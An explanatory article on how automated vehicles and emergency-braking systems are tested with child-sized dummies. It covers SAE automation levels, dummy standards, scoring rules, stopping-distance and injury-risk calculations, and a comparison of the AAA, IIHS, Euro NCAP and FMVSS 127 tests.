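# Tests of automated vehicles with child-sized dummies, and what the results show about safety

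## What a child-dummy test is and what it records

A child-dummy test checks whether a vehicle brakes for a dummy with the size and shape of a child. Carmakers run these tests while developing a vehicle, and rating bodies run them to score new cars for buyers. Journalists and campaigners also stage their own and often film them. The dummy is a target that a car can strike, and it ranges in size from a toddler to a child of about seven.

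A run is one approach by one vehicle to the dummy. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, describes a typical run in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). Two parked cars line the near side of the road. The test car approaches at a steady speed between 10 and 60 km/h. A moving platform carries the dummy out from behind the parked cars at 5 km/h, timed so that the test car and dummy will collide unless the car slows. Nobody presses the brake pedal. The run ends when the car stops or touches the dummy, or when the dummy has left the car's path. Instruments record speed and position throughout, but the public usually learns only whether the car touched the dummy.

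The meaning of that result depends on which system was supposed to brake, what kind of figure represented the child, and what the testers counted as a pass.

### Who is supposed to brake

Many runs test automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes briefly when the car's sensors detect a likely collision. A human drives the car and remains responsible for braking throughout. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the international engineering association SAE, sets out the field's standard vocabulary, including the six levels, from 0 to 5, used in almost every discussion of automated vehicles. It does not count AEB as driving automation, because a momentary intervention does not take over any part of the driving.

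At Level 0 a human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings and momentary help such as automatic emergency braking (AEB). A Level 1 feature controls either the steering or the speed. A Level 2 feature controls both while a human watches the road. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is switched on. At Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without anyone's help, but works only within set conditions, such as one district of a city. Level 5 has no such restriction.

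A supervised driving system is a Level 2 system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver "must steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety", according to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). The best-known example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). In *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence it assembled for European regulators, Tesla classes FSD as Level 2 and gives the driver full responsibility for supervising it. Tesla also correctly points out that the level describes who is responsible for what, not how well the system drives, so a Level 2 system may brake for children very well or very badly.

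A Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi, has no human supervisor. If a child steps into the road, the system must brake, so SAE treats crash avoidance as part of what such a system does.

A collision with the same dummy therefore means different things for different systems. With AEB, it shows that a backup did not prevent a collision after the human driver, or the robot standing in for one, did nothing. With a driverless system, it shows that the system, as the only driver, hit the dummy. Supervised systems fall between the two. Testers usually want to know what the system does alone, so the person at the wheel deliberately does not intervene, although a driver on the road is supposed to. ISO and SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) does not use the term "system failure" for momentary lapses at Levels 1 and 2 that come from inherent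 design limits. By that definition, a supervised system that hits a dummy may have reached a limit that the driver was there to cover. That makes braking the driver's duty, but it does not show whether a driver who had been watching the car drive itself would have braked in time.

A result for one kind of system also does not carry over to another, even within a single car. In an AEB run, the testers set the approach speed, and AEB has only the last moments to act. A supervised or driverless system chooses its own speed, within limits, and might slow down beside a row of parked cars before anything appears. A car that hits the dummy in a 50 km/h AEB run might have approached more slowly or faster under its driving system. Even when the systems share cameras and computers, they can run different software with different braking thresholds.

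Automatic emergency braking (AEB) and Full Self-Driving (FSD) can also be active at the same time. Tesla reports how often AEB activates in cars that FSD is driving, so when a Tesla with FSD switched on stops for a dummy, either system may have stopped it. SAE automation levels apply to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the vehicle, so a report that "the car" hit a child dummy is incomplete unless it names that feature.

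### From seeing to stopping

A car must complete several steps to stop for a child who appears in front of it. ISO and SAE list these as detection, recognition, classification, preparation of a response, and execution of that response. For a child dummy, it helps to divide the steps a little more finely.

- **Sensing.** Light, radar waves or laser pulses from the dummy have to reach the car's sensors. A parked van, low sun or dirt on a lens can prevent it.
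- **Detecting.** Software has to pick out an object from the sensor data.
- **Classifying.** The software has to label the object as a person, and not as a bin, a post or a shadow.
- **Predicting the path.** It has to estimate where the person will be in the next second or two. A child who stands at the kerb and a child who runs off it can look nearly identical in a single image.
- **Deciding.** It has to compute that a collision is likely enough to justify hard braking.
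- **Braking.** The brakes have to build up pressure and the tyres have to grip.

A car can hit the dummy because of a fault at any of these links, or without any fault if the dummy comes out too late for any car to stop. A collision therefore does not establish that the car failed to detect the dummy.

Engineers have to compromise when they set how much evidence of a pedestrian a system needs before it brakes. A system that brakes on very weak evidence will also brake when no one is there, and risks being hit by traffic behind it. In Euro NCAP's head-on tests between cars, a manufacturer whose system cuts speed by more than 35 km/h must document that the system rarely brakes without cause in ordinary driving. When a car brakes late and hits a dummy, the reason may be a threshold set high to avoid false braking rather than poor sensing.

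The driver can also affect the result. In many cars, pressing the accelerator firmly overrides AEB, so Euro NCAP has its laboratories release the pedal once the car has slowed by 5 km/h. Manufacturers who seek credit for robustness against driver input must also declare which steering and pedal movements override the system. The result depends on the brakes and tyres too, so laboratories prepare both before testing. They make twenty moderate stops from 56 km/h and three harder ones from 72 km/h for the brakes, then drive laps of a circle for the tyres. If an informal test uses a car with worn tyres or takes place on a damp road, the result partly reflects those conditions.

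Euro NCAP groups the complications it adds to its basic scenarios by the stages of the same chain. "Perception" covers rain, fog, glare, darkness, clutter and unusual clothing. "Decision & Control" covers changes in the dummy's speed, starting point or heading, and a human at the controls instead of a robot. A car could handle all the complications in one group and still do badly on those in the other.

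An observer can only sometimes tell which step failed when a car hits the dummy. If the car sounded a warning or slowed before the collision, its sensors had picked up something. AEB by definition responds to the detection of a likely collision, so a car that brakes from 50 to 15 km/h and then hits the dummy detected it but braked too late or too weakly. If the car neither warned nor slowed, the software may have found no object, classified the object as harmless, predicted that it would stay out of the lane, or been overridden by the driver pressing the accelerator. Telling these causes apart requires the car's internal records, which outside testers seldom have. With FSD, even the records may not show which one occurred, because Tesla describes the system's core as a neural network that learned to imitate good human driving, not as a set of written rules.

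Likewise, a successful stop does not prove that the car recognised the dummy as a child, because the car may have braked for an unidentified obstacle in its lane.

### What the dummy reproduces

Euro NCAP's child dummy follows *Road vehicles* (2018), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The dummy represents a running child of six or seven, leaning about 12 degrees from upright. Its legs move as a person's do, so they return a characteristic spread of speeds to radar (the micro-Doppler effect) that a rigid object on a trolley does not. The overall radar reflection should match that of a real pedestrian of the same size, and the manufacturer checks it against limits taken from measurements of people. Skin surfaces must be skin-coloured and must not shine, and ISO recommends a black long-sleeved T-shirt and blue jeans for clothing. The platform that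 carries the dummy must also be inconspicuous, so the shoes may be no more than 25 mm above the road and the dummy must not appear to float.

MESSRING's *Euro NCAP Pedestrian Targets* (2024) lists a maximum impact speed of 60 km/h for its commercial dummies. 4activeSystems' *4activePA* (2024) lists moving arms and head, heating and other colours as options, so a basic dummy has none of these. The lack of heating would matter when testing a car with a thermal camera. The US Code of Federal Regulations has a similar but shorter definition, which describes its child test mannequin by appearance and radar cross section, meaning how large an object appears on radar.

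ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025) introduced the first standard targets for smaller children, an infant of 9 to 12 months and a two-year-old. ISO describes the two-year-old as able to run and quickly change position, but current test procedures use both targets only when stationary, at vehicle speeds up to 30 km/h and mainly for parking. The targets' radar properties are partly estimated, since ISO recommends measuring older children and scaling the figures down. A good result with the seven-year-old dummy is therefore weak evidence of how a vehicle would respond to toddlers in moving traffic.

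Standard dummies do not glance at the car, hesitate at the kerb, turn back for a ball or stop suddenly in the lane, as a child might. Euro NCAP's test method rules out such behaviour in crossing runs, because a run is invalid unless the dummy holds its speed to within 0.2 km/h and its line to within 5 cm. Some runs use a different speed, a shorter run-up or a path up to 20 degrees off the usual one, but the laboratory sets these variations beforehand. This consistency lets testers compare cars, but it removes much of what makes children hard to predict. It also removes cues, such as a child looking the wrong way, that an attentive driver would use to slow down early.

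People often choose shop mannequins and inflatable figures for demonstrations because they look like children to the human eye. These figures lack the certificate that ISO requires for a standard target, a document stating which sensors the target suits and how the manufacturer verified it. A shop mannequin usually has rigid legs and an unknown radar reflection, and an inflatable figure is mostly air inside a thin skin. If a car hits one, the carmaker can reply that the software would have recognised a real child. ISO requires a target to suit only the sensing technologies in use, so the maker of a camera-only system cannot reasonably blame an odd radar reflection. It might still blame stiff legs or a gliding motion, because cameras record those too.

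### What counts as a pass

Testers can record at least four outcomes: whether the car touched the dummy, how fast it was going when it did (the impact speed), how much it had slowed by then, and whether it warned the driver. Euro NCAP defines contact as the moment the outline of the car's front reaches an imaginary box around the dummy, whereas an amateur video shows only visible touching.

Euro NCAP grades its child crossing runs in coloured bands based on impact speed. In a run that starts at 60 km/h, a car that stops before hitting the dummy is graded green and gets full marks. An impact at up to 10 km/h gets three quarters of the marks, up to 20 km/h a half, up to 30 km/h a quarter, and anything faster gets none. Because measurements vary between laboratories, a car that the manufacturer predicted would be green is still graded green if it hits the dummy at less than 2 km/h.

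An invented example shows the effect on a pass rate, the share of runs that meet the criterion. In ten runs from 60 km/h, a car stops short of the dummy four times and hits it once at 1 km/h, twice at 8 km/h, twice at 18 km/h and once at 40 km/h.

| Criterion | Runs that pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Impact below 2 km/h | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Impact at 10 km/h or less | 7 of 10 | 70% |
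| Impact at 30 km/h or less | 9 of 10 | 90% |

One could accurately report either that this car hit the child dummy in most runs or that it avoided or softened the collision in nine out of ten. It would earn 75% of the marks under the colour bands if the 1 km/h touch is counted as green. Even in the worst run, the car loses more than half of its kinetic energy by slowing from 60 to 40 km/h.

Other Euro NCAP tests have different pass criteria. Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026), a reversing car fails if it hits the child dummy at all. In another test in the same protocol, the car creeps towards a stationary child dummy and the tester then floors the accelerator, as a confused driver might. The car passes if it cuts power from the engine or motor, even if it still rolls into the dummy. In warning tests, which Euro NCAP runs with adult pedestrian and cyclist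 dummies, the car passes if it gives an alert at least 1.7 seconds before the predicted collision. The laboratory may end the run as soon as the alert sounds, so a pass doesn't show whether a driver would have braked.

If a car falls short of its manufacturer's prediction in a basic run, Euro NCAP allows two more runs at the manufacturer's expense, and the car passes if it succeeds in both. A car can therefore hit the dummy once and still be recorded as passing. Some published pass rates do not count dummy runs. Tesla's 99.7% figure for crosswalks, for example, counts FSD's encounters with crosswalks on fixed routes through six European cities.

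## The time and distance available when a child steps out

Even a car that detects a child at once needs time and distance to stop. How much it needs depends on its speed, its response delay and how hard it brakes. A simple calculation shows which collisions a car could avoid and how fast it would hit the child in the others.

### Stopping distance and impact speed

Let v be the car's speed in metres per second, t the response delay in seconds (from the child becoming visible to the brakes taking effect) and a the deceleration in metres per second squared. During the delay the car keeps its speed and covers v·t. It then needs v/a seconds to stop. Its speed falls evenly from v to zero, so it averages v/2 and covers v²/(2a) while braking. The stopping distance is the sum of the two parts:

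d = v·t + v²/(2a)

With a 0.3 s delay before braking and a deceleration of 8 m/s², which is a hard stop on a dry road, a car travelling at 20 mph (8.9 m/s) stops in about 7.7 m and 1.4 s. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), it stops in about 15.3 m and 2.0 s. This 50% increase in speed doubles the stopping distance because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A child walking at 5 km/h covers about 2.0 m while the slower car stops and 2.7 m while the faster one does. Either distance is enough to get from the side of a parked car to the middle of a passing car's path.

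Now suppose the child appears at a distance D that is shorter than the stopping distance. The car has only D − v·t left for braking, and each metre of braking takes 2a off the square of its speed. The impact speed v_i is therefore given by:

v_i² = v² − 2a(D − v·t)

If a child appears 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, the car hits the child at about 20 mph. At 20 mph, the same car stops with more than 2 m to spare. This is because a braking car loses most of its speed at the end. The first five metres of braking from 30 mph reduce its speed by less than 8 mph, while the last five take it from 20 mph to a standstill. If the distance to the child (D) is shorter than the distance the car travels before the brakes act (v·t), the car hits the child at full speed.

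### Measured delays and wet roads

A delay of 0.3 s is optimistic. The European Union's approval rules for driverless vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, use similar figures, but these are assumptions about what a good system can do. The rules assume 0.1 s to start emergency braking and another 0.3 s for the brakes to build up to 6 m/s². This amounts to a delay of about 0.25 s in the formula, because the car already slows a little during the build-up.

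Taylor (2024), in *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, measured how long ordinary cars took to brake for an adult dummy that walked out from behind a covered fence. He hired ten models from 2019 to 2022 and drove them towards the dummy at 20 and 30 mph. He timed each run from when half the dummy was visible until the car reached full braking. The median was 1.17 s, and single runs ranged from 0.76 to 1.97 s. In 12 of the 207 runs, all involving the same two cars, the car did not brake at all, and the median excludes these runs.

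The cars had typically slowed by 2 mph by the time they reached full braking from 30 mph. Allowing for that, Taylor's median corresponds to a t of about 1.06 s, which gives a stopping distance of 25.5 m. Some of the delay may be deliberate, since the dummy appeared 1.4 to 1.8 s before the predicted collision and a system might wait until only hard braking could prevent it. A delay of about this length is still consistent with AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), in which none of four cars avoided a child dummy at 30 mph.

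Human drivers are not obviously slower to react than automated vehicles. In *Driver reaction times to familiar but unexpected events*, Coley, Wesley and colleagues (2008) put drivers in a simulator where pedestrians and cars emerged into their path. Drivers took 0.85 s on average to brake on the first run, when they did not expect a hazard. At 30 mph a car covers 11.4 m in that time, so it would hit a child who appeared 10 m ahead before it began to slow.

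Even this figure is probably too favorable to drivers, because it leaves out the time the brakes take to build up force, and people who know they are in a study tend to be attentive. Coley and colleagues also describe a road experiment in which a researcher rolled a barrel in front of unsuspecting drivers, who took 1.5 s on average to brake. According to the National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), most measured response times fall between 0.5 and 2.5 s, and American road designers use 2.5 s to cover most drivers. A car at 30 mph travels more than 33 m in 2.5 s.

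A reasonable deceleration for a wet road is 6.5 m/s². Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, take this as the low end of what ordinary cars achieve, allowing for differences in grip. Braking at this rate adds 2.6 m to the stopping distance from 30 mph, much less than the 7.4 m added by the simulator drivers' slower response. Ice can increase the distance far more. Graubohm and colleagues note that deceleration in winter can fall below 1 m/s², and even at 1 m/s², braking from 30 mph takes about 90 m.

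| Case | Speed | Delay t | Deceleration a | Stopping distance | Impact speed if the child appears 10 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 20 mph | 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 7.7 m | Stops in time |
| Worked example | 30 mph | 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 15.3 m | 20 mph |
| Wet road | 30 mph | 0.3 s | 6.5 m/s² | 17.9 m | 23 mph |
| Simulator driver | 20 mph | 0.85 s | 8 m/s² | 12.6 m | 14 mph |
| Simulator driver | 30 mph | 0.85 s | 8 m/s² | 22.6 m | 30 mph |
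| Median measured AEB | 30 mph | 1.06 s | 8 m/s² | 25.5 m | 30 mph |

### When the child comes into view

In a test, the layout of the obstacles and the timing of the dummy set the distance D. On a street, D depends on where the parked cars stand, how fast the child moves and where the approaching car is when the child steps out.

A child who walks straight out from just in front of a parked van comes into view at about the moment they pass its side. They then cross the gap g between the van and the path of the approaching car, which takes g/u seconds at speed u. A child walking at 5 km/h crosses a 1 m gap in 0.72 s. Graubohm and colleagues point out that children can run at least twice as fast, and a child running at 10 km/h crosses the same gap in 0.36 s.

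A car travelling at 30 mph covers 9.7 m in the 0.72 s that the walking child takes to reach its path. If the car is closer than that when the child appears, its front passes before the child gets there, although the child may still walk into its side. If the car is more than 15.3 m away, it can stop in time, given the short delay and dry road of the worked example. Between 9.7 and 15.3 m, the car will hit the child even if it brakes that promptly, unless it swerves or the child stops. The 10 m example falls in this range. For the running child, the range starts at 4.8 m.

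The range shrinks as the car slows, and it disappears when v is no more than 2a(g/u − t). With a 1 m gap, this limit is 24 km/h (15 mph) for the walking child and 3.5 km/h, slower than a walk, for the running child. Widening the gap to 2 m raises the running child's limit to 24 km/h, so moving over in the lane can help as much as slowing down a lot. With the simulator drivers' delay of 0.85 s and a 1 m gap, no speed is low enough, because even the walking child enters the car's path before the brakes act.

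A child also comes into view sooner when crossing farther from the parked vehicle, because a camera behind the windscreen looks past the vehicle's corner at a shallow angle and covers a little of the space in front. If the camera is 15 m short of that corner and 1.9 m to the side of it, a child crossing half a metre beyond the corner comes into view only about 6 cm before drawing level with the vehicle's side. At 3 m beyond the corner, that distance is 38 cm, which gives the car an extra quarter of a second if the child is walking.

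Whether a parked vehicle hides a child depends partly on the height of its bonnet. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, measured the height of the bonnet's front edge on vehicles that had struck pedestrians. The median was 75 cm for cars and 109 cm for pickup trucks. An average five-year-old is about 108 cm tall, so a child standing close in front of a parked car is visible roughly from the chest up, while a pickup hides the same child completely. Most adults would be visible over both. Graubohm and colleagues add that a roof-mounted sensor could have a view over low bonnets and rule out a hidden pedestrian well in advance. A tall camper van would block that view, so for such cases they recommend wide-angle sensors at the front corners of the car. Even when the top of a child's head is in view, detection isn't guaranteed,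 because the software may need more of the body in view before it labels the object as a person.

### Slowing before anyone appears

Better braking cannot prevent a collision with a child who appears inside the unavoidable range. The collision can be avoided only if the car is already going more slowly when the child appears. A human driver or a driving system can slow the car in advance, but automatic emergency braking (AEB) cannot.

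With a delay of 0.3 s on a dry road, a car can stop within 10 m from any speed up to 23 mph. Slowing from 30 mph to 23 mph beforehand would therefore have prevented the collision in the worked example.

To rule out every such collision, a car would have to slow down far more. Graubohm and colleagues simulated an automated car that always drives slowly enough to stop for someone who might step out. They assumed a 1 s delay, a deceleration of 6.5 m/s² and a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s. On a 50 km/h street, to pass one camper van with a 1 m gap, the car had to start slowing about 20 m before the van and briefly drop below 1 m/s. On a narrower street with a 30 km/h limit and three camper vans, its average speed past the vans fell from 30 to about 10 km/h, and the whole stretch took 29 s instead of 17 s. Even at these speeds, the car might not have stopped in time for a running child.

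Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, rejects the most cautious version of this approach. In documents that Graubohm and colleagues quote, the company calculates that a car prepared for a sprinting pedestrian would have to pass parked cars at less than 1 m/s even with 5 m to spare, and calls this "too defensive". Human drivers do not drive like that either. Graubohm and colleagues accept that some of these collisions will remain unless streets are redesigned, for instance by moving parked cars away from the lane. But they object to developers deciding privately how many are acceptable. They have a point, because a developer chooses the speed of a whole fleet rather than of one car, as a driver does.

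The European Union rules show how hard it is to write such a choice into law. A driverless vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian comes out from behind an obstacle, the vehicle need only cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact. Yet the car in the worked example, even with its very short delay, slows by only 15 km/h in the 10 m available. It would need 11.4 m to comply. Graubohm and colleagues also consider the requirement physically impossible to meet in some situations. A vehicle could comply more often by approaching slowly enough to stop before impact.

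ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, welcomed the draft rules' requirement for anticipatory behaviour but complained that the rules included no explicit assessment of it. In a separate letter, ETSC criticised the walking speed of 5 km/h because it is an average and about half of all pedestrians walk faster. The rules have since become stricter for one narrow use, cars that park themselves. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), such a car must adapt its speed "in an anticipatory manner" and avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. This is realistic in a car park, where the rules cap the car's speed at 30 km/h.

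A test run with a fixed approach speed doesn't measure whether a system would slow down before a child steps out. Slowing early matters on the road, and it became an issue after a driverless taxi hit a child in Santa Monica.

### Impact speed and injury

Monfort and Mueller, of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, estimated injury risk from 202 recent American crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian. They weighted the cases because severe crashes were overrepresented in their databases. The risk of serious injury or death reached 10% at an impact speed of 15 mph and 50% at 30 mph. The risk of death alone reached 10% at 31 mph and 50% at 42 mph.

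Their formula gives a risk of serious injury or death of about 21% at the 33 km/h (20 mph) impact in the worked example, compared with about 51% if the car had not braked. Both would fail a test that requires no contact. The risk also depends on the type of vehicle, particularly at higher speeds. At 15 mph it was 9% for a car of median bonnet height and 11% for a pickup, but at 35 mph it was 52% for the car and 90% for the pickup.

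None of those 202 pedestrians was a child. Monfort and Mueller excluded everyone under 16 because the height of a vehicle's front end affects a short person differently. Their formula includes age, and entering an age of seven lowers the risk in the worked example from 21% to about 8%. But that estimate extends a trend among adults to an age for which they had no data, and the studies that include children don't support such a low figure.

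Haus and Gabler (2019), in *Development of an Injury Risk Curve for Child Pedestrians in the U.S*, fitted a curve to data on children under 15. For a child 120 cm tall, it gives a risk of serious injury or death of about 31% at 33 km/h and 69% at 48 km/h, well above the adult figures. The evidence is limited to 93 children, 5 of whom died, struck by vehicles of the 1990s. Haus and Gabler found no significant difference in risk between a child of 138 cm and a 30-year-old adult, but with so few cases they could easily have missed one.

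In *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, Schubert, Babisch and colleagues analysed a much larger set of German data, covering 2,524 frontal strikes by passenger vehicles between 1999 and 2021. They found that children had a higher risk of injury than young adults, but they counted people up to age 17 as children, so the result is weak evidence about the risk to a seven-year-old. There is good evidence that a slower impact is much less dangerous for a child, but the exact percentages for young children remain uncertain.

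## Official and consumer tests of emergency braking

A motoring organisation, an insurers' institute, a rating body and a government regulator have each designed a test of automatic emergency braking (AEB) in which a child dummy comes out from behind parked cars. The tests differ in speed, lighting, number of runs and scoring, and a car can do well in one and badly in another.

### AAA's test of four cars in 2019

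AAA, the American motoring organisation, reported in October 2019 that cars hit a child dummy in 89% of runs at 20 mph. It tested four popular midsize saloons of that model year, each from a different manufacturer, on a dry, flat road at a California speedway. A moving platform carried the dummy out at 5 km/h from between two stationary saloons, which were about 1.5 m apart in the next lane. The dummy came into view 1.5 to 2 seconds before the predicted collision. It was a commercial model, the 4activePA, the size of a seven-year-old (114 cm tall), so the results are hard to blame on a crude target.

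Each car made at least four runs at 20 mph, and a fifth if it had warned the driver in any of the first four. A car went on to 30 mph only if it had braked in at least three of its runs at 20 mph.

| Car (2019 model) | Collisions at 20 mph | Impact speeds at 20 mph | Collisions at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 of 5 runs | 17 to 21 mph | 5 of 5 runs |
| Honda Accord | 3 of 5 runs | 7, 11 and 20 mph | 5 of 5 runs |
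| Tesla Model 3 | 5 of 5 runs | 19 to 20 mph | Not run |
| Toyota Camry | 4 of 4 runs | 20 mph | Not run |

The 89% therefore represents 17 collisions in 19 runs, and only the Accord ever stopped in time. AAA also states in its fact sheet for the study that no test vehicle avoided the dummy at 30 mph. Only two of the four cars were tested at that speed, because the Tesla and the Toyota had braked too rarely at 20 mph to qualify.

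Slow braking explains only a few of these collisions. In 12 of the 19 runs at 20 mph, the car was still travelling at 19.5 mph or more when it reached the dummy. The dummy was in view for at least 1.5 s, in which time a car at 20 mph covers 13.4 m. The car can stop in 7.7 m if the brakes take effect after 0.3 s. Even with a delay of about 1.06 s, the median Taylor measured on cars from 2019 to 2022, it would have slowed to roughly 9 mph before the impact. The cars that barely slowed had either not recognised the dummy as a person or not judged a collision likely enough to brake.

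Small differences in when the Accord began braking affected whether it hit the dummy. In the two runs in which it stopped in time, it began braking 6.2 and 6.4 m from the dummy. In two others, it began braking at 4.1 and 3.6 m and hit the dummy at 7 and 11 mph, respectively. In the remaining run, it neither warned nor braked, although the set-up was the same. A single run could have made the car look much better or worse than it did across all five.

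AAA's test does not show whether the cars were worse at detecting children than adults, because the child dummy was smaller than the adult one and also came out from behind parked cars. Either difference could explain the worse result. In the basic adult test, the dummy crossed in plain view, and the cars avoided it in 40% of runs at 20 mph. The Camry stopped for the adult in all five runs at 20 mph and did not react to the child at all. Its owner's manual warned that the system might miss pedestrians who run out from behind a vehicle, which suggests that the obstruction was the cause. However, Taylor's cars braked in about 94% of runs for an adult dummy that walked out from behind a fence, so an obstruction did not prevent every system of that period from braking.

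AAA moved both its adult and child dummies at 5 km/h, which it describes as an adult's walking speed and a child's running speed. That is slow for a run, so a child who darted out would have given the cars less time to react.

AAA expected the scenario to challenge human drivers too. A driver at 20 mph who braked after 0.85 s, the average delay in Coley and colleagues' simulator, could just have stopped within the 13.4 m available. A driver who took 1.5 s, like those who braked for a real barrel, would have hit the dummy at full speed.

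These figures are for cars that are now seven years old. AAA retested AEB in 2025 but reported results for adult dummies at night, so those results do not show whether AEB has improved for children who step out from behind parked cars.

### The insurers' test

Nearly all new cars sold in the United States now have automatic emergency braking (AEB). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars on behalf of insurers, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit AEB to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) that they sell in the country. The last vehicles to get it were heavy pickups and vans such as the Ford F-250 and the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500. But a buyer cannot tell how well a car's AEB responds to a child just from knowing that the car has it.

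The institute began rating pedestrian braking in 2019. In one scenario, a child dummy came out from behind two parked vehicles in daylight. The car approached at 20 and then 40 km/h (12 and 25 mph), with five runs at each speed. The score depended on how much the car slowed on average, and the final grade combined results from the child and adult dummies. Nine of the first eleven small SUVs earned one of the top two grades.

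These results look much better than AAA's from the same year, but the tests differed in ways that favour a better result. The cars were different models, and the top speed was 40 km/h rather than AAA's 30 mph. With a 0.3 s delay before braking, a car needs about 11 m to stop from 40 km/h and 15.3 m from 30 mph. A car that did poorly with the child dummy could also raise its grade in the adult runs.

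A car's rating also depends on how the test is scored. AAA's Accord avoided the dummy in only two of its five runs at 20 mph, but it cut its speed by an average of about 12 mph, or more than half, across all five. A test that gives points for slowing down would have given it substantial credit.

### Euro NCAP's obstructed child

Euro NCAP tests a wider range of conditions. Its 2026 protocol combines six approach speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, with three points on the car's front where it would hit the dummy: a quarter, half and three quarters of the way across. These 18 combinations apply both by day and by night, making 36 in all. At night the car uses dipped headlights under specified lighting.

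The point of impact affects how difficult the test is because it changes how long the dummy is in view. On a car 1.8 m wide, the dummy travels 0.45 m less to reach the quarter point than to reach the middle. A dummy moving at 5 km/h is therefore in view for about a third of a second less, and a car at 60 km/h covers 5.4 m in that time.

Two dark vehicles form the obstruction. A small family car, with a bonnet 65 to 85 cm high at the front edge, is nearest the dummy's path, and a small SUV 1.5 to 1.8 m tall is next to it. The dummy's head and shoulders show above the car's bonnet, so a camera might detect them slightly before the dummy clears the car.

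In other respects the conditions are close to ideal. The car and its tyres are new, and the track is dry with good grip. There is no rain, visibility exceeds 1 km, and the laboratory avoids driving towards or away from direct sun. If the driver can adjust how early the system warns or brakes, the laboratory chooses the middle setting. If the carmaker asks, the laboratory may also drive the car up to 100 km on ordinary roads before the test to calibrate the sensors.

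Laboratories test only some of the 36 cells. Before testing begins, the carmaker predicts a colour band for each cell. Euro NCAP divides the cells into a standard range, which holds the basic conditions, and a harder extended range. It then randomly picks three standard and two extended cells for daytime tests, and the same numbers for night tests. It excludes any cell that the carmaker predicted would be red, the band that earns no points.

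The score is based on the carmaker's predictions, and random checks determine how much of it the carmaker keeps. If all three checks in the standard range confirm the predictions, the carmaker keeps the whole score. If two do, it keeps 67%. If only one does, it keeps 33% if it had supported its predictions with approved simulations, and nothing otherwise. This deters exaggeration, but some errors will get through. If one cell in six were worse than predicted, three random checks would miss every such cell at least half the time.

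A car can also score highly and still hit the dummy. Suppose a car stops in time from every speed up to 50 km/h, but from 60 km/h it hits the dummy at 25 km/h. Each green cell earns full marks, and each cell at 60 km/h earns a quarter. If each speed had the same number of cells, the car would receive about 88% of the standard marks. That seems fair for a car that handles most urban speeds well, but a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell at which speeds the car fails.

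The star rating is an even weaker guide to how a car responds to children, because the obstructed-child scenario contributes only 2.5 of the 60 points that Euro NCAP awards for frontal collisions. In principle, a car could fail every run in this scenario and still earn 96% of those points. Readers need the scenario's own result to judge how a car responds to a child behind parked cars.

### The American safety standard

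A car with a poor rating can still go on sale, but in the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 will set a minimum that every new car must meet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted the standard in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins, explains that it covers passenger cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds and gave most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, including in collisions between vehicles as well as those with pedestrians.

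In the child test, the dummy comes out from behind two parked cars at 5 km/h in daylight. The car may approach at any speed from 10 to 50 km/h, and it must not touch the dummy. This is stricter than Euro NCAP's scoring at the same speeds, because a gentle impact earns no partial credit. It is more lenient in testing only in daylight and only up to 50 km/h, not 60 km/h. The extra speed matters because, even with a delay of only 0.3 s, a car needs about 16 m to stop from 50 km/h and more than 22 m from 60 km/h.

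The first version of the standard, published in May, contained a mistake in the obstructed pedestrian test. NHTSA corrected it in November 2024 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* and rejected most other requests for changes. Descriptions of the test layout based on the May text may therefore be wrong.

All four tests use a dummy the size of a six- or seven-year-old child that moves at 5 km/h from behind parked vehicles.

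| Test | Approach speed | Light | Runs | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, 2019 | 32 and 48 km/h | Day | 4 or 5 per car at 32 km/h; 5 each for two of the four cars at 48 km/h | Contact and speed lost |
| IIHS, 2019 | 20 and 40 km/h | Day | 5 at each speed | Average speed lost |
| Euro NCAP, 2026 | 10 to 60 km/h | Day and night | 5 random cells by day and 5 by night | Impact speed, in colour bands |
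| FMVSS 127 | 10 to 50 km/h | Day | Any speed in the range | No contact |

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the American deadline to 1 September 2031 for major manufacturers and to 2032 for small ones. Although the announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, argued that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". As evidence, the agency cited preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speeds and in low light.

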